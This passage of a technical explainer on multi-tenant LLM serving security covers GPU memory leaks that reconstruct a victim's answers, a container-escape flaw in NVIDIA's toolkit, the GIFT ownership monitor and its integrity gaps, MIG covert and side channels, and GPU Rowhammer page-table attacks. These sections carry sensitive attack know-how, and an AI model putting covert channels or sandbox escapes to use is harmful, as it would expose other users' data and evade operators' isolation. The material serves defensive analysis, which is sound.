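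The amount of leaked data depends on the chip. The AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, on which Trail of Bits tested the attack, has 84 compute units with 64 KB of local memory each. One call to a listening kernel can therefore capture 84 × 65,536 bytes, or about 5.5 MB. The victim ran a 7-billion-parameter model with about 33 layers, so the leak added up to about 181 MB per query.

That isn't enough to capture the whole computation, since many layers work with hundreds of megabytes, but the attack needs only two parts of it. The listener first collects about 80 MB of the model's weights, enough to recognize which public model the victim is using. It then captures the input to the last layer, a vector of about 4 KB that fits entirely in local memory. The model multiplies this vector by a large weight matrix to score every possible next token. The attacker downloads the matrix with the rest of the public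 model, repeats the multiplication and reads the victim's answer token by token.

The recovered text contained a few errors. A token appeared twice if the listener ran twice in a row, and was missing if the listener ran at the wrong moment. Sometimes a related word appeared instead, such as "Facebook" in place of another company's name. Trail of Bits had replaced one kernel in the victim's software, llama.cpp, with a version that used local memory the way optimized libraries usually do. The experiment proves that the chip leaked, but the unmodified program would have required a more complicated attack.

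Trail of Bits tested 11 devices from seven vendors and found the leak on GPUs from Apple, Qualcomm and AMD. Google observed it on some Imagination GPUs. NVIDIA and Arm confirmed that their devices were unaffected, and tests found no leak on Intel's. NVIDIA may have already addressed the problem because of earlier leaks. Sorensen and Khlaaf (2024), the paper reporting the Trail of Bits findings, cites previous work in which NVIDIA GPUs leaked memory between processes and across virtualized environments.

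By the time of the disclosure, Apple had fixed its A17 and M3 processors, Qualcomm had a firmware patch for some devices and Imagination had released a new driver version. AMD took longer. Its security bulletin, *GPU Memory Leaks*, describes a new operating mode that stops processes from running in parallel and clears registers between them. Drivers with this fix began to appear in May 2024, but the bulletin's last revision, in July 2025, still gave October 2025 as the target date for some consumer cards.

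The new mode is off by default, so installing the latest driver isn't enough to get this protection. AMD expects the mode to slow down systems that would otherwise run several processes at once, and to slow them more as the number of processes grows, but gives no figures.

Trail of Bits had expected products that divide a GPU among virtual machines, such as NVIDIA's vGPU and AMD's MxGPU, to prevent the leak, though it said it lacked conclusive evidence. But AMD's bulletin lists separate fixes for leaks between virtual machines on two data center chips, the MI210 and the MI300X. A hypervisor that separates two operating systems in CPU memory doesn't automatically clear the local memory of a GPU they share.

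Local memory also has to be cleared before another user's kernel can run. One set of open-source drivers for AMD GPUs already erased local memory, but in a separate kernel, so a listener waiting in the queue could run after the victim's kernel and before the erasing one. To prevent this, the chip has to treat the computation and the clearing as a single operation that nothing can interrupt.

Faults in the memory chips can also break the separation between GPU processes. Infosecurity Magazine's *GPU Rowhammer Attack Enables Privilege Escalation and Full System Compromise* describes GPUBreach, a 2026 Rowhammer attack that works this way.

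### Escaping from a container

For a container to use a GPU, software outside the container must connect it to the host's driver and chips. The NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which many cloud services use, does this for each new container by running small programs called hooks on the host with full administrator rights.

*NVIDIAScape*, by the cloud security company Wiz, describes how a flaw in one of these hooks let customers break out of their containers. The hook inherited environment variables (settings that a program reads when it starts) from the container's image, the package of files that the customer supplies. A customer could therefore set these variables to make the hook, a privileged program outside the container, run the customer's own code. That gave the customer full control of the host, including the data and models of every other customer on it. The flaw, CVE-2025-23266, has a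 severity score of 9.0 out of 10.

To exploit the flaw, an attacker had to run their own container, so someone who could only chat with Ana's assistant couldn't use it. But if the company behind the assistant rented GPUs from a cloud that put several customers' containers on one machine, another customer could have gone from running code on that machine to controlling it, and then read Ana's letter from the engine's memory.

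NVIDIA published a fix in July 2025. Wiz had found a similar flaw in the same toolkit the year before. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* describes a later one, a race condition in versions up to 1.19.0 that lets an attacker change something after the toolkit checks it but before the toolkit uses it. This could again lead to code execution and higher privileges. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026), an entry in the database of Spain's cybersecurity institute, gives a publication date of July 1, 2026, and a severity score of 8.5. Version 1.19.1 fixes the flaw.

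Wiz recommends adding at least one stronger barrier, such as virtualization, and never relying on containers alone. The repeated flaws support this advice, but software that shares GPUs among virtual machines, such as NVIDIA's vGPU, has flaws too. Security NEXT's *NVIDIA製GPU関連ソフトに脆弱性* (2026), a Japanese news report on NVIDIA's security bulletin of September 30, 2026, lists 98 flaws in the GPU driver, 63 of them high-severity, and at least one critical flaw in the vGPU software. A virtual machine with a whole GPU to itself doesn't need vGPU, but it still needs a GPU driver.

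### An engine that handles only ciphertext

Even a perfect virtual machine would not separate Ana and Ben inside the engine they share. In *Here is a GIFT*, Shi and colleagues accept this sharing and design a service in which users don't have to trust the engine. They count 146,000 lines of code and 31 published vulnerabilities in vLLM, which also loads 244 software libraries and changed about 7,500 times in a year. Checking all that code, and rechecking it after every change, would be impractical.

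The system, GIFT (GPU Information Flow Tracking), relies on the engine being able to do most of its work without reading anyone's text. To put Ana's request in a batch and assign blocks to it, the engine needs the number of tokens but not their content. GIFT therefore encrypts the tokens and moves control of the GPU to the monitor, a separate program of 5,600 lines that runs in its own virtual machine. Each engine needed changes to fewer than 120 lines of code to work with GIFT.

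Ana's and Ben's requests would pass through GIFT as follows:

1. At startup, the monitor loads the model's weights, labels their memory as parameters and registers the kernels that the model needs. It later refuses to run any other kernel.
2. Ana's device turns her request into tokens and encrypts each one with a key that only she and the monitor have. Before encryption, the device adds a random number to each token, so the same word looks different every time. Ben's device does the same with his key.
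3. The engine receives ciphertext from both users, forms a batch and assigns KV blocks. It then asks the monitor to run a kernel and states which tokens belong to whom.
4. The monitor decrypts each token with the stated owner's key, copies it to the GPU and records the owner of that memory. If the engine presents Ana's tokens as Ben's, decryption with Ben's key fails and nobody learns the text.
5. Before each kernel, the monitor checks the owners of everything the kernel will read. In the attention step for Ana, all the KV blocks in her row must be hers. If one belongs to Ben, the monitor refuses to start the kernel. Otherwise, it records Ana as the owner of the result.
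6. The last kernel selects the next token for each user. The monitor encrypts Ana's new token with her key and returns it to the engine, which adds it to her request and forwards it to her device.

In the Alice and Bob demonstration, the check in step 5 would have found Alice's blocks in Bob's row. Shi and colleagues base this claim on an analysis of the design and don't report running the attack against the monitor.

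If GPU memory runs short, the engine can have the monitor move a user's KV cache into the monitor's own protected memory. The monitor keeps the ownership records and restores them when the blocks return to the GPU. It also prevents reads from any memory without a recorded owner, so a kernel can't read data from a region that the engine released earlier.

### How the monitor tracks ownership

Tracking every number through the GPU would be far too slow, since it made programs run 2.5 to 5.7 times slower in earlier research. Shi and colleagues instead work out in advance how each kernel moves data and turn the result into a short rule.

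Suppose a kernel adds a fixed vector of weights to every row of a table. Under the kernel's rule, the monitor checks that the vector is labelled "parameters", looks up the owner of each input row and assigns that owner to the matching output row. For a table of B rows with H numbers each, this takes 2B + 1 operations, while tracking the kernel's individual instructions would take 7BH. For the 1,540 rows of Ana's and Ben's prompts, with 8,192 numbers per row, that is 3,081 operations instead of about 88 million.

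The monitor also finds the record for each piece of memory that the engine specifies for the kernel, checks that its size is right and makes sure that no two pieces overlap unintentionally. Then, for each output, it checks that all the user data going into it have the same owner, who also becomes the owner of the output. A kernel that calculated a common rounding scale from both Ana's and Ben's rows would fail this check.

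Developers write the first description of each kernel by hand. They then use scripts to help translate the kernel from CUDA into C++ and run KLEE, a tool that explores a program's possible paths using symbols instead of actual values. KLEE checks that the kernel has no possible data flows missing from the description. Shi and colleagues prepared rules for 29 families of kernels, which cover models such as Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5.

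While the GPU is running one kernel, the monitor checks the next on the CPU, so most of the checking takes no extra time. But a GPU can also run several operations at once, so one kernel could be reading Ana's KV cache while a background transfer overwrites it with Ben's. The monitor would record the result as Ana's even though it contained Ben's data. To prevent this, the monitor records which operations last read and wrote each piece of memory, and doesn't let a new operation start if it would conflict with an unfinished one.

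The rules depend on accurate descriptions of the kernels. A rule tracks the rows that a kernel should read, not the addresses it actually reads. If a kernel calculates a wrong address for very large batches, as vLLM's did in CVE-2026-73558, the monitor can't detect the error while the service is running. KLEE would have to find it beforehand, in a translated version of the kernel. If a kernel's source code isn't available, developers have to infer the rule from samples of its behavior, which Shi and colleagues acknowledge may miss some flows. Engine updates also bring new kernels, and each type needs a rule before the monitor will run it.

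### What GIFT costs

Shi and colleagues built GIFT into vLLM and into DistServe, an engine that separates prefill from decode. They also built GIFT-CC, which uses confidential computing to protect the data from the machine's operator. They summarize the throughput loss as 4 to 10.7 percent. The table shows the largest loss in each set of tests.

| System | Engine | GPU | Loss compared with the ordinary engine | Loss compared with the ordinary engine under confidential computing |
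|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIFT | DistServe | A800 | 2.3% | – |
| GIFT | vLLM | A800 | 4.1% | – |
| GIFT-CC | DistServe | H100 | 6.7% | 2.4% |
| GIFT-CC | vLLM | H100 | 3.2% | 1.7% |
| GIFT-CC with speculative decoding | Not stated separately | H100 | 10.7% | 2.1% |

In speculative decoding, the engine predicts several tokens ahead and the large model checks them together. Most of the 10.7 percent comes from encrypted traffic between the CPU and the GPU, which confidential computing requires with or without GIFT. The ownership checks add little overhead. Across all tests, GIFT and GIFT-CC used at most 1.24 extra CPU cores and 130 MB of extra memory.

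These figures probably understate the overhead for a service like Ana's assistant, because the tests don't seem to have included prefix caching. Shi and colleagues don't list it among the optimizations they turned on. GIFT's encryption also interferes with prefix caching, because the random numbers keep the engine from matching identical tokens. Even if the engine could match them, Ana and Ben couldn't share a block that has a single owner. The company's instructions would need a separate copy under each user's key, which could cause delays like those that Yan and Zhang measured with separate caches.

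Many providers scan answers for harmful content or remove the reasoning trace before the user sees it. Under GIFT, they would also have to change how they do this, because their software would see only ciphertext. They could move these functions into the monitor, but that would make it larger, and its small size is one of the main reasons to trust it.

The monitor also depends on other software that users have to trust. In GIFT-CC, this includes a reduced version of Linux with about a million lines of code and a GPU driver with 1.4 million. GIFT without confidential computing adds the hypervisor. Shi and colleagues consider this acceptable, partly because they found no public vulnerabilities in CUDA over the past decade. That argument is less convincing after NVIDIA's bulletin of September 2026, which listed 98 flaws in the GPU driver. Even so, users no longer have to trust the engine and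 its libraries, which contain 3.6 million lines of code.

### What a compromised engine can still do

GIFT's threat model excludes side channels, denial of service and the integrity of results, so a compromised engine can observe the length and timing of Ana's request and can deny her service. GIFT incidentally closes one side channel, because Ben can't use response times to find out whether Ana sent a particular text if his requests never reuse her blocks.

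Excluding integrity matters most for cross-user injection. GIFT stops the direct form, in which one user's data enter another user's computation. If the engine passed on the altered table entry from the chest-pain test, the monitor would find two owners in the patient's row and refuse to run the kernel. But if Rowhammer changed the entry in GPU memory, the monitor might miss it, because it saves time by checking its own copy of the block table instead.

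An attacker who controls the engine can also change Ana's answer without using anyone else's data. Suppose Ben controls the engine while memory still holds blocks from an older conversation in which Ana asked about last year's letter. He could add those blocks to her row. The ownership rule allows this because the blocks belong to Ana, and the model might then describe last year's results as if they were new. He could also drop the last blocks of the current letter, or repeat or rearrange her encrypted tokens. GIFT encrypts each token individually so that the engine can split and extend requests, and Shi and colleagues describe nothing that ties a token to its position or conversation.

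This is still cross-user injection, because Ben's actions change what the model tells Ana. But GIFT makes the injection much harder to control, because Ben can't read the letter or insert a sentence of his own and has to guess from lengths and timing which blocks to move. He would probably find it easier to make the answer wrong than to control its content.

Ana might not notice if a well-written summary left out the last paragraph of her letter. A service that gives medical advice would also need to check that the model processed the right tokens in the right order, and GIFT doesn't provide that check.

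### The cost of an engine or a chip for each tenant

If Ana had her own engine, she wouldn't depend on ownership rules to keep Ben's blocks out of her row. But each engine needs its own copy of the model. Suppose four tenants share a GPU with 80 GB of memory and use an 8-billion-parameter model that takes up 16 GB. One shared engine leaves 64 GB for the KV cache, while four separate engines leave 16 GB in total, or 4 GB per tenant. Llama-3.1-8B uses 128 KiB of cache per token, so separate engines would reduce the total capacity from about 488,000 tokens to 122,000.

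Separate engines also generate text more slowly. Reading 16 GB of weights for one decode step takes about 4.8 milliseconds on an NVIDIA H100. A shared engine can produce a token for each of the four tenants in one such step, while four engines have to read four copies of the weights, which takes about 19 milliseconds. Running the engines concurrently barely helps, because they share the same memory bandwidth. This calculation ignores the time to read the KV cache, which is the same in both cases, so the relative difference shrinks when conversations are long.

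With larger models, separate engines can't fit on one chip. The weights of the 80-layer model take 140 GB, so each tenant would need at least two 80 GB GPUs, and a hundred small clinics would need at least two hundred. If each clinic used its GPUs 5 percent of the time, the provider would pay for twenty hours of GPU time for every hour of use. GIFT's loss of up to 10.7 percent is small by comparison, even if giving up shared prefixes adds to it.

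Giving each tenant its own devices costs more but protects tenants better. They don't share a batch, a queue or a prefix cache, so one tenant's requests can't affect the rounding in another's results or be inferred from response times on the chip. An attacker who takes over one tenant's engine still has to break out of its virtual machine to reach another tenant, and GIFT's integrity gap doesn't arise between tenants.

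The extra cost also depends on the tenant's size. A hospital group with enough traffic to fill its own batches would lose little by having its own GPUs, because it would use most of their capacity. But if Ana and Ben are both patients of that group, their requests would still share an engine.

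## Dividing one chip into hardware partitions

NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) divides one GPU into as many as seven partitions, each of which runs programs as if it were a smaller GPU. It gives customers that can't keep a whole GPU busy, such as a small clinic, an option between sharing an undivided chip and having their own.

A partition, like a virtual machine, contains a whole engine. Suppose Ana's clinic and Ben's company each run their own engine in separate partitions of one GPU.

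### What each partition gets

NVIDIA calls the compute units of its GPUs streaming multiprocessors, or SMs. When an SM reads from memory, the request passes through a switch called the crossbar to a bank of the L2 cache, which all SMs normally share. If the data aren't there, a memory controller fetches them from the memory chips.

MIG gives each partition its own SMs, crossbar ports, L2 cache banks, memory controllers and memory, as *Behind Bars* (Gu, Levine and colleagues, 2026) describes. NVIDIA's vGPU software on its own divides the memory between virtual machines but lets them take turns on all the SMs, according to *TunneLs for Bootlegging* (Zhang, Allen and colleagues, 2023).

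Partitions still share some hardware and software. All of them use the same link to the CPU and the same last-level cache for address translations. On one newer chip, they also share the counters used to decide when to move data from CPU memory to GPU memory. If the provider assigns the partitions to containers, the tenants share the GPU driver too. *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024), a survey, names other units whose isolation researchers should examine, such as the command processor.

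### Two tenants on one GPU

NVIDIA's A30 has 24 GB of memory. When Zhang, Allen and their co-authors divided one in two, each partition got 28 SMs and 12 GB. The 8-billion-parameter model from the earlier example takes up 16 GB, so it doesn't fit in one partition. If the clinic and the company store each weight in one byte instead of two, the model takes up 8 GB and fits.

| | One engine for both tenants | An engine in each partition |
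|---|---|---|
| SMs | 56, shared | 28 each |
| Memory | 24 GB, shared | 12 GB each |
| Model weights | 8 GB, stored once | 8 GB each |
| Left for the KV cache | 16 GB, or about 122,000 tokens | 4 GB each, or about 30,500 tokens |

Each tenant loses access to 12 GB, even while the other is idle. The second copy of the weights also halves the total space for the KV cache. These figures exclude the memory an engine needs for temporary results, and counting it would make the partitions look worse.

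Each partition also gets only half of the memory bandwidth. A whole A30 can read the 8 GB of weights in about 8.6 milliseconds, and half of one takes about 17. Two engines that take turns on an undivided A30 would need the same 17 milliseconds to produce one token each. When Ben's company stops working, the clinic's engine would speed up on the undivided chip, but in a partition its speed stays the same. The clinic gets slower answers at those times, but it can't tell from its own speed whether Ben's company is busy.

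Partitioning wastes less memory on larger chips. MIGServers' *Configuring NVIDIA MIG* shows an RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell divided into two 48 GB partitions. With the same model, each would have 40 GB for the KV cache, and the second copy of the weights would take up only 9 percent of the total. Many small partitions are less efficient: seven 10 GB partitions on an 80 GB H100 leave 10 GB unused, and the model would leave just 2 GB of each partition for the KV cache.

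### Partitions on AMD's MI300X

AMD has a similar feature called Core Partitioned X-celerator (CPX). The MI300X has eight compute dies, and CPX presents each one to software as a separate GPU. The partitions therefore follow the chip's physical structure, and each die has its own L2 cache. But all eight dies share a larger cache, and a separate setting determines whether the memory is also divided.

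There is less evidence about how well these boundaries hold. Gu and colleagues reported their attack on MIG to AMD because the designs are similar, but they had no AMD GPU to test it on. AMD separately fixed a problem that let leftover data pass between virtual machines on the MI300X, which shows at least that dividing this chip's compute units was not enough to isolate them.

### The last-level translation cache

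Like a CPU, a GPU looks up physical addresses in a page table stored in its own memory. Because a lookup takes several memory reads, the GPU keeps recent translations in a translation lookaside buffer (TLB). On the A30 and A100, the TLB has three levels. The first serves a pair of SMs, the second a larger cluster of them and the third the whole chip. MIG assigns each cluster to a single partition, so partitions do not share the first two levels.

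Zhang and colleagues found that MIG partitions share the third-level TLB. They changed page table entries and checked whether the GPU still used the old translations, which could only have come from a TLB. The third level had the same size and structure whether MIG was on or off, and one partition could evict translations that another had stored there.

They used this to build a covert channel, in which a program with access to secret data sends it to a program that shouldn't receive it. The receiver repeatedly times reads from two groups of pages, whose translations are stored in different halves of the third level. To send a 0, the sender reads enough of its own pages to displace the receiver's translations in one half. To send a 1, it does the same in the other half. A read takes more than 1,250 clock cycles when its translation is missing, instead of fewer than 850.

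Neither program needs special privileges. On a commercial cloud that rented out partitions of an A100, the channel carried 31 kilobits per second with an error rate of about 0.2 percent, and 25 kilobits per second while a model was training on the sender's partition. Sending Ana's 1,000-token prompt, at 17 bits per token, would take about half a second. Sending her KV cache, at 128 KiB per token, would take more than nine hours, so a thief would send the text instead.

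Ben would first need a program inside the clinic's partition, such as a manipulated software library. That program could usually send the letter over the network instead, so the channel matters most when the clinic has cut its engine off from the network. Without such a program, Zhang and colleagues learned much less. In a preliminary test, they correctly identified which of six machine learning frameworks another partition was running every time. They reported the flaw to NVIDIA in October 2022, and NVIDIA opened a ticket but had sent no update by the time they published.

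*Improving Multi-Instance GPU Efficiency via Sub-Entry Sharing TLB Design* (2024) reports that the shared third-level TLB can also slow down tenants when nobody is attacking. Its redesigned TLB raised performance by 30.2 percent on average. This seems to conflict with Zhang and colleagues' finding that ordinary programs rarely reach the third level, but page size may explain the difference. A second-level TLB on these chips has 2,048 entries, each covering 16 pages. With 2 MB pages it covers 64 GB, which is enough for most partitions, but with the 64 KB pages that the later paper describes it covers only 2 GB.

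TLBs can reveal more when the victim's activity is distinctive. Jin, Guo and Zhang used them to spy on one virtual machine from another that shared the same NVIDIA GPU. They identified websites that virtual desktop users visited and found hidden opponents in a video game.

### Barriers that cross the cache partitions

MIG divides the L2 cache but not the last-level TLB. Gu and colleagues confirmed on an H100 that a program in one partition can't push another partition's data out of the cache. But they found that memory barriers affect the whole chip. A barrier is an instruction that makes a program complete earlier memory operations before it starts later ones, and the GPU also issues barriers whenever a program launches a kernel.

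In one experiment, a program in one partition only counted, while a program in another launched kernels or managed memory. NVIDIA's profiling tool attributed up to 42,000 barriers to the counting program, compared with about 1,000 when the other partition was idle.

Cloud customers often can't use the profiling tool, so Gu and colleagues looked for an effect that any user could measure. Barriers in one partition slowed a particular load instruction in another by about 0.7 percent. This slowdown is noticeable because the instruction's timing is otherwise very steady.

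Each language model launches kernels with characteristic timing, so an attacker with ordinary user rights and their own partition could recognize which model another tenant was running. The timing also changes between prefill and decode, so the attacker could measure how long each phase took and estimate the number of input and output tokens. Gu and colleagues note that these numbers can give clues about the topic of the task. Sun and Xiao's definition of leakage excludes input and output lengths.

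### Page faults and page migration

Partitions can also interfere with each other through the driver. When a GPU program accesses a page that is still in CPU memory, the GPU records a page fault and interrupts the CPU, and the driver copies the page. If several tenants cause faults at the same time, some have to wait.

MIGraine, a 2026 attack by Di Santi, Di Dio and Giuffrida, exploits this waiting. According to *PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026), the attack leaks information between MIG partitions even when the provider assigns them to separate virtual machines through vGPU, which gives each tenant its own driver. *PAGE404* mentions MIGraine only in passing and doesn't say which GPU it ran on, what privileges it needed or what it recovered.

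*PAGE404* is about NVIDIA's GH200, which combines a CPU and a GPU in one module. The GPU can read CPU memory directly, and 256 hardware counters record how often it reads each region. When a counter reaches 256 reads, the driver moves the page being read to GPU memory. Nazaraliyev and colleagues found that all MIG partitions share these counters.

An attacker can read a page 254 times, wait, and read it twice more. The page moves if its counter kept its value during the wait, so a page that stays suggests that another program has probably taken over the counter. As a covert channel, this carried 8,500 bits per second with 1.5 percent errors. The attacker could also identify which of ten programs was running in another partition with about 94 percent accuracy, but the researchers had modified those programs to keep their data in CPU memory. An engine that keeps its KV cache in GPU memory would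 barely affect the counters.

The second attack measures how long the driver takes to move a page once the count reaches 256. The driver serves every partition, so the delay grows when another tenant starts a program or allocates memory. Nazaraliyev and colleagues used the pattern of delays to identify which of 20 language models a victim was running, with up to 94 percent accuracy. Accuracy fell to 72 percent when they trained their classifier on one cloud provider's machine and tested it on another's. They also estimated the number of tokens for a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model, with an average error of 4.6.

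These results would be hard to repeat against a service like Ana's assistant. The token estimates come from 20 short prompts processed one at a time, and the longest answers, at 128 tokens, took about 40 seconds. The attacker could tell that each answer had ended because the victim's program shut down. A serving engine runs continuously and answers many requests together, so this signal would be missing. The test across two clouds relied on the burst of activity while the model loads, which happens only when an engine starts.

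NVIDIA told the researchers that it doesn't consider the leak a security issue because it is coarse and because untrusted tenants don't share NVLink, its fast connection between chips. Nazaraliyev and colleagues reply that their attack doesn't require shared NVLink. They recommend giving each partition its own counters and driver. MIGraine suggests that separate drivers may not be enough, because the software that manages the virtual GPUs still serves all of them.

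The table compares the attacks whose setup is known. In each, MIG was on and the attacker was an ordinary user with a separate partition.

| Shared mechanism | Hardware | What the attacker learned without an accomplice | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-level TLB | A30, A100 | The machine learning framework | Zhang and colleagues |
| Memory barriers | H100 | The language model, approximate token counts, or which graph a program was processing | Gu and colleagues |
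| Access counters | GH200 | Which of ten modified programs was running | Nazaraliyev and colleagues |
| Driver delays | GH200 | The language model and approximate token counts | Nazaraliyev and colleagues |

None of these attackers read another partition's memory or changed its results. For Ana's clinic, the evidence so far suggests that MIG protects the content of her letter much better than it hides when and for how long the engine runs.

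### Links between chips

Partitions also share the GPU's link to the CPU. In *Veiled Pathways*, Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) exploited how GPUs allocate bandwidth on this link to bypass MIG's isolation, again without administrator rights.

Even tenants with whole GPUs can interfere with each other if their GPUs are linked. *Spy in the GPU-box* (Dutta, Naghibijouybari and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this on a DGX-1, an NVIDIA server with eight P100 GPUs, which predate MIG. When one GPU reads another's memory over NVLink, the data go into the L2 cache of the GPU that owns the memory. An ordinary user on one GPU could therefore reserve memory on a second GPU, fill part of its cache and time later reads to see whether a victim there had pushed out the first user's data.

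The resulting covert channel carried 3.95 megabytes per second, about a thousand times as much as the TLB channel. By watching the cache, Dutta and colleagues could also identify the victim's program and count the neurons in one layer of a small neural network.

*NVBleed* (2025) measured traffic on the links themselves, on P100s and on a cloud server with eight V100s. Its covert channel was much slower, at about 71 kilobits per second. The earlier attack may be difficult on newer servers because, according to the survey of confidential computing, the attacker needs access to another GPU's memory, which an H100 in confidential mode may not allow. A provider that rents out whole GPUs can prevent this attack by blocking different tenants' GPUs from accessing each other's memory.

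### How Rowhammer works on a GPU

So far the attacker has only observed, but Rowhammer lets them change data in memory without writing to it. A memory chip stores each bit as a small electric charge that leaks away, so the chip has to refresh it regularly. Reading one row of cells many times in quick succession speeds up the leakage in neighboring rows. If a cell loses too much charge before the next refresh, its bit flips.

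The attacker first has to work out which addresses belong to neighboring rows, since NVIDIA doesn't reveal physical addresses to ordinary programs. According to the project page of GPUHammer, the first such attack on a GPU, two reads take longer when they are from the same memory bank than when they are from different banks. The researchers timed pairs of reads to work out which addresses share a bank.

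An attacker who flips a bit in a page table can gain access to other programs' memory, whereas flipping a bit in a model's weights makes its answers worse. On recent NVIDIA GPUs, a page table entry contains a 28-bit number that gives the page's location in units of 4 KB. If the bit worth 512 flips, the location changes by 2 MB. The attacker arranges memory so that the new location holds another page table. Their program can then write to that table as ordinary data and fill it with entries that point anywhere in GPU memory.

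Two defenses make this harder. Target Row Refresh, inside the memory chip, monitors for rows with unusually many reads and refreshes their neighbors early. Error-correcting code (ECC) stores extra bits with each word of memory. According to CyberInsider, the version on NVIDIA's workstation cards corrects one flipped bit per word and detects two. Three flips can look like a different single error, so ECC may "correct" the word to a wrong value.

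### From GPUHammer to GPUThor

*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) demonstrated the first Rowhammer bit flips on a GPU, an RTX A6000 with GDDR6 memory. It found only eight flips, in four memory banks, but The Hacker News (2026) reports that these were enough to reduce a model's accuracy by up to 80 percent. NVIDIA advised customers to turn on ECC, which stopped the attack.

In April 2026, three teams independently showed that an attacker could go much further than in the first attack. One attack, GDDRHammer, caused an average of 129 bit flips per bank on the A6000, according to TechRadar's *Rowhammer attacks have crossed into GPUs and threaten full system control*. That is about 64 times the first attack's two per bank. *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (Schneier, 2026) reports that a second attack, GeForge, caused 1,171 bit flips on the RTX 3060, a consumer card, and 202 on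 the A6000. Both attacks corrupt GPU page tables and then use the GPU to read and write CPU memory.

The input-output memory management unit (IOMMU) limits which parts of CPU memory a device can access. Sims reports in *New Rowhammer attack can grant kernel-level control on Nvidia workstation GPUs* that turning on the IOMMU helps against such attacks. The third attack, GPUBreach, works even with the IOMMU on. The GPU needs access to some of its driver's buffers, so the IOMMU has to allow it. GPUBreach corrupts data in these buffers, which triggers bugs in the driver and gives the attacker full control of the operating system. The Hacker News reports that the attack also extracted secret keys from an NVIDIA encryption library.

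ECC also stopped GPUBreach, according to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*. These attacks caused at most hundreds of flips per gigabyte, so two rarely fell in the same word. If ECC protects 8-byte words and flips occur at random places, 100 flips per gigabyte give a chance of about 1 in 27,000 that at least one word in a gigabyte gets two. Under the same assumptions, 377,000 flips per gigabyte would put two flips in about 530 words per gigabyte, and three flips in an average of one word per two gigabytes.

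GPUThor, which Lin, Qu, Rajeev and Saileshwar disclosed in August 2026, reached that number. Earlier attacks read the rows next to their target about as often as decoy rows meant to divert the Target Row Refresh defense. GPUThor concentrates its reads on the adjacent rows. The defense acts only once every 72 refresh intervals, which left room for 6.6 times the effective intensity, according to TechRadar's *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected*.

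| Attack | Cards | Reported flips without ECC | With ECC on |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | RTX A6000 | 8 in four banks | Stopped |
| GDDRHammer | RTX A6000 | 129 per bank on average | Slower but still possible, according to Sims |
| GeForge | RTX 3060, RTX A6000 | 1,171 and 202 | – |
| GPUBreach | RTX A6000 | At most hundreds per gigabyte | Stopped |
| GPUThor | RTX A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000 | 72,000 to 377,000 per gigabyte | Double errors and two wrongly corrected triple errors |

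TechRadar reports that GPUThor lets an ordinary GPU program take full control of the host. With ECC on, however, the team saw only two triple errors, so an attacker may need time or luck to get a useful one. Double errors are easier to cause. ECC detects them but can't repair them, and on an A6000 they forced a reset every two hours, which ended every program on the GPU. Within a day, the card flagged itself for replacement.

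The team informed NVIDIA in April and several cloud companies later, and planned to publish its code on November 15. TechRadar found no patch. Leaving ECC on still makes sense, although it reduces performance by about 10 percent, because it stops the weaker attacks and corrects most bit flips from the stronger one.

All of these cards use GDDR6 memory. The A30, A100 and H100 use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which has a different physical structure, so these results don't show whether an attacker can flip bits in HBM.

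The A-series workstation cards don't support MIG either, so these attacks didn't test its boundaries. In principle, MIG should help, because each partition has its own memory controllers and memory chips, and Rowhammer only affects neighboring rows in the same bank. Ben could still try to corrupt his own partition's page table so that it points to the clinic's memory. Experiments are needed to find out whether the hardware would block access to such an address.

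A virtual machine with a whole GPU should contain attacks like GPUBreach, because the driver that GPUBreach takes over would run inside the attacker's own virtual machine, where the attacker may already have full control. With containers, the attacker would take over the driver that all tenants share.

### Separate paths for prompts, data and reasoning

MIG and CPX divide a chip between customers. A chip could instead divide the work on a single request, with separate hardware paths for Ana's question, her letter and the model's reasoning. None of the chips above does this, and none of the studies of them mentions a shipping accelerator that does.

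The GPU can identify which partition a memory request comes from, but within a partition, the keys and values of the letter are the same kind of numbers as those of the question. An engine could label the blocks of each and a chip could store them in separate memory, but attention would still use both, so the hidden sentence in Ana's letter can still influence the answer.

Operators could use ordinary partitions to separate part of the work, for example by giving each of CaMeL's two model instances half of an A30. A wrong entry in one engine's block table could then no longer give it access to the other's KV blocks. The memory overhead would be the same as for two tenants, and the letter could still supply a false appointment date.

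The reasoning is harder to separate because the same model writes both the reasoning and the answer. A chip could keep the reasoning's keys and values in a separate memory and clear it once the answer is complete, but the answer's cached keys and values would still depend on the reasoning.

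## Encrypted and attested accelerators

A partition stops Ben's company from accessing the clinic's memory, but whoever operates the machine can still read all of it. Confidential computing uses hardware to shut the operator out of a protected area, called a trusted execution environment. In a process called attestation, the hardware signs a statement of which software is running inside, and Ana's device checks this statement before it sends the letter. This protects her from the operator, but whether it also protects her from Ben depends on the software inside the area.

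### How the letter reaches a protected GPU

NVIDIA calls its H100, from the Hopper generation, the first confidential computing GPU. It needs a CPU that can protect a whole virtual machine, such as one with Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP. NVIDIA has published few details, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed the process from patents, open-source drivers and intercepted traffic. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper, describes how keys reach the protected area. Taken together, the two accounts give this route for Ana's letter:

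1. **Protected virtual machine.** The CPU encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor never receives. An operator who copies the memory gets only ciphertext.
2. **Measured startup.** The machine hashes each piece of software before running it and adds the hash to a register: new value = H(old value, hash of the next component). As with the chained keys of the prefix cache, a change to one component changes the final value.
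3. **GPU startup.** The GPU runs only firmware with a valid NVIDIA signature. It then agrees on a secret with the driver in the virtual machine, and both derive 44 keys from it for different kinds of traffic.
4. **Attestation of the GPU.** Every GPU has a unique key, burned in at the factory, which certifies a second key that signs a report of 64 measurements. A program in the virtual machine compares them with NVIDIA's reference values and checks that NVIDIA hasn't revoked the certificates.
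5. **Attestation of the machine and release of keys.** The virtual machine generates a pair of encryption keys. The hardware signs a document that contains the register values and the public key. The model's owner checks it and releases the key to the weights. Ana's device checks it too, then encrypts the letter so that only this virtual machine can decrypt it.
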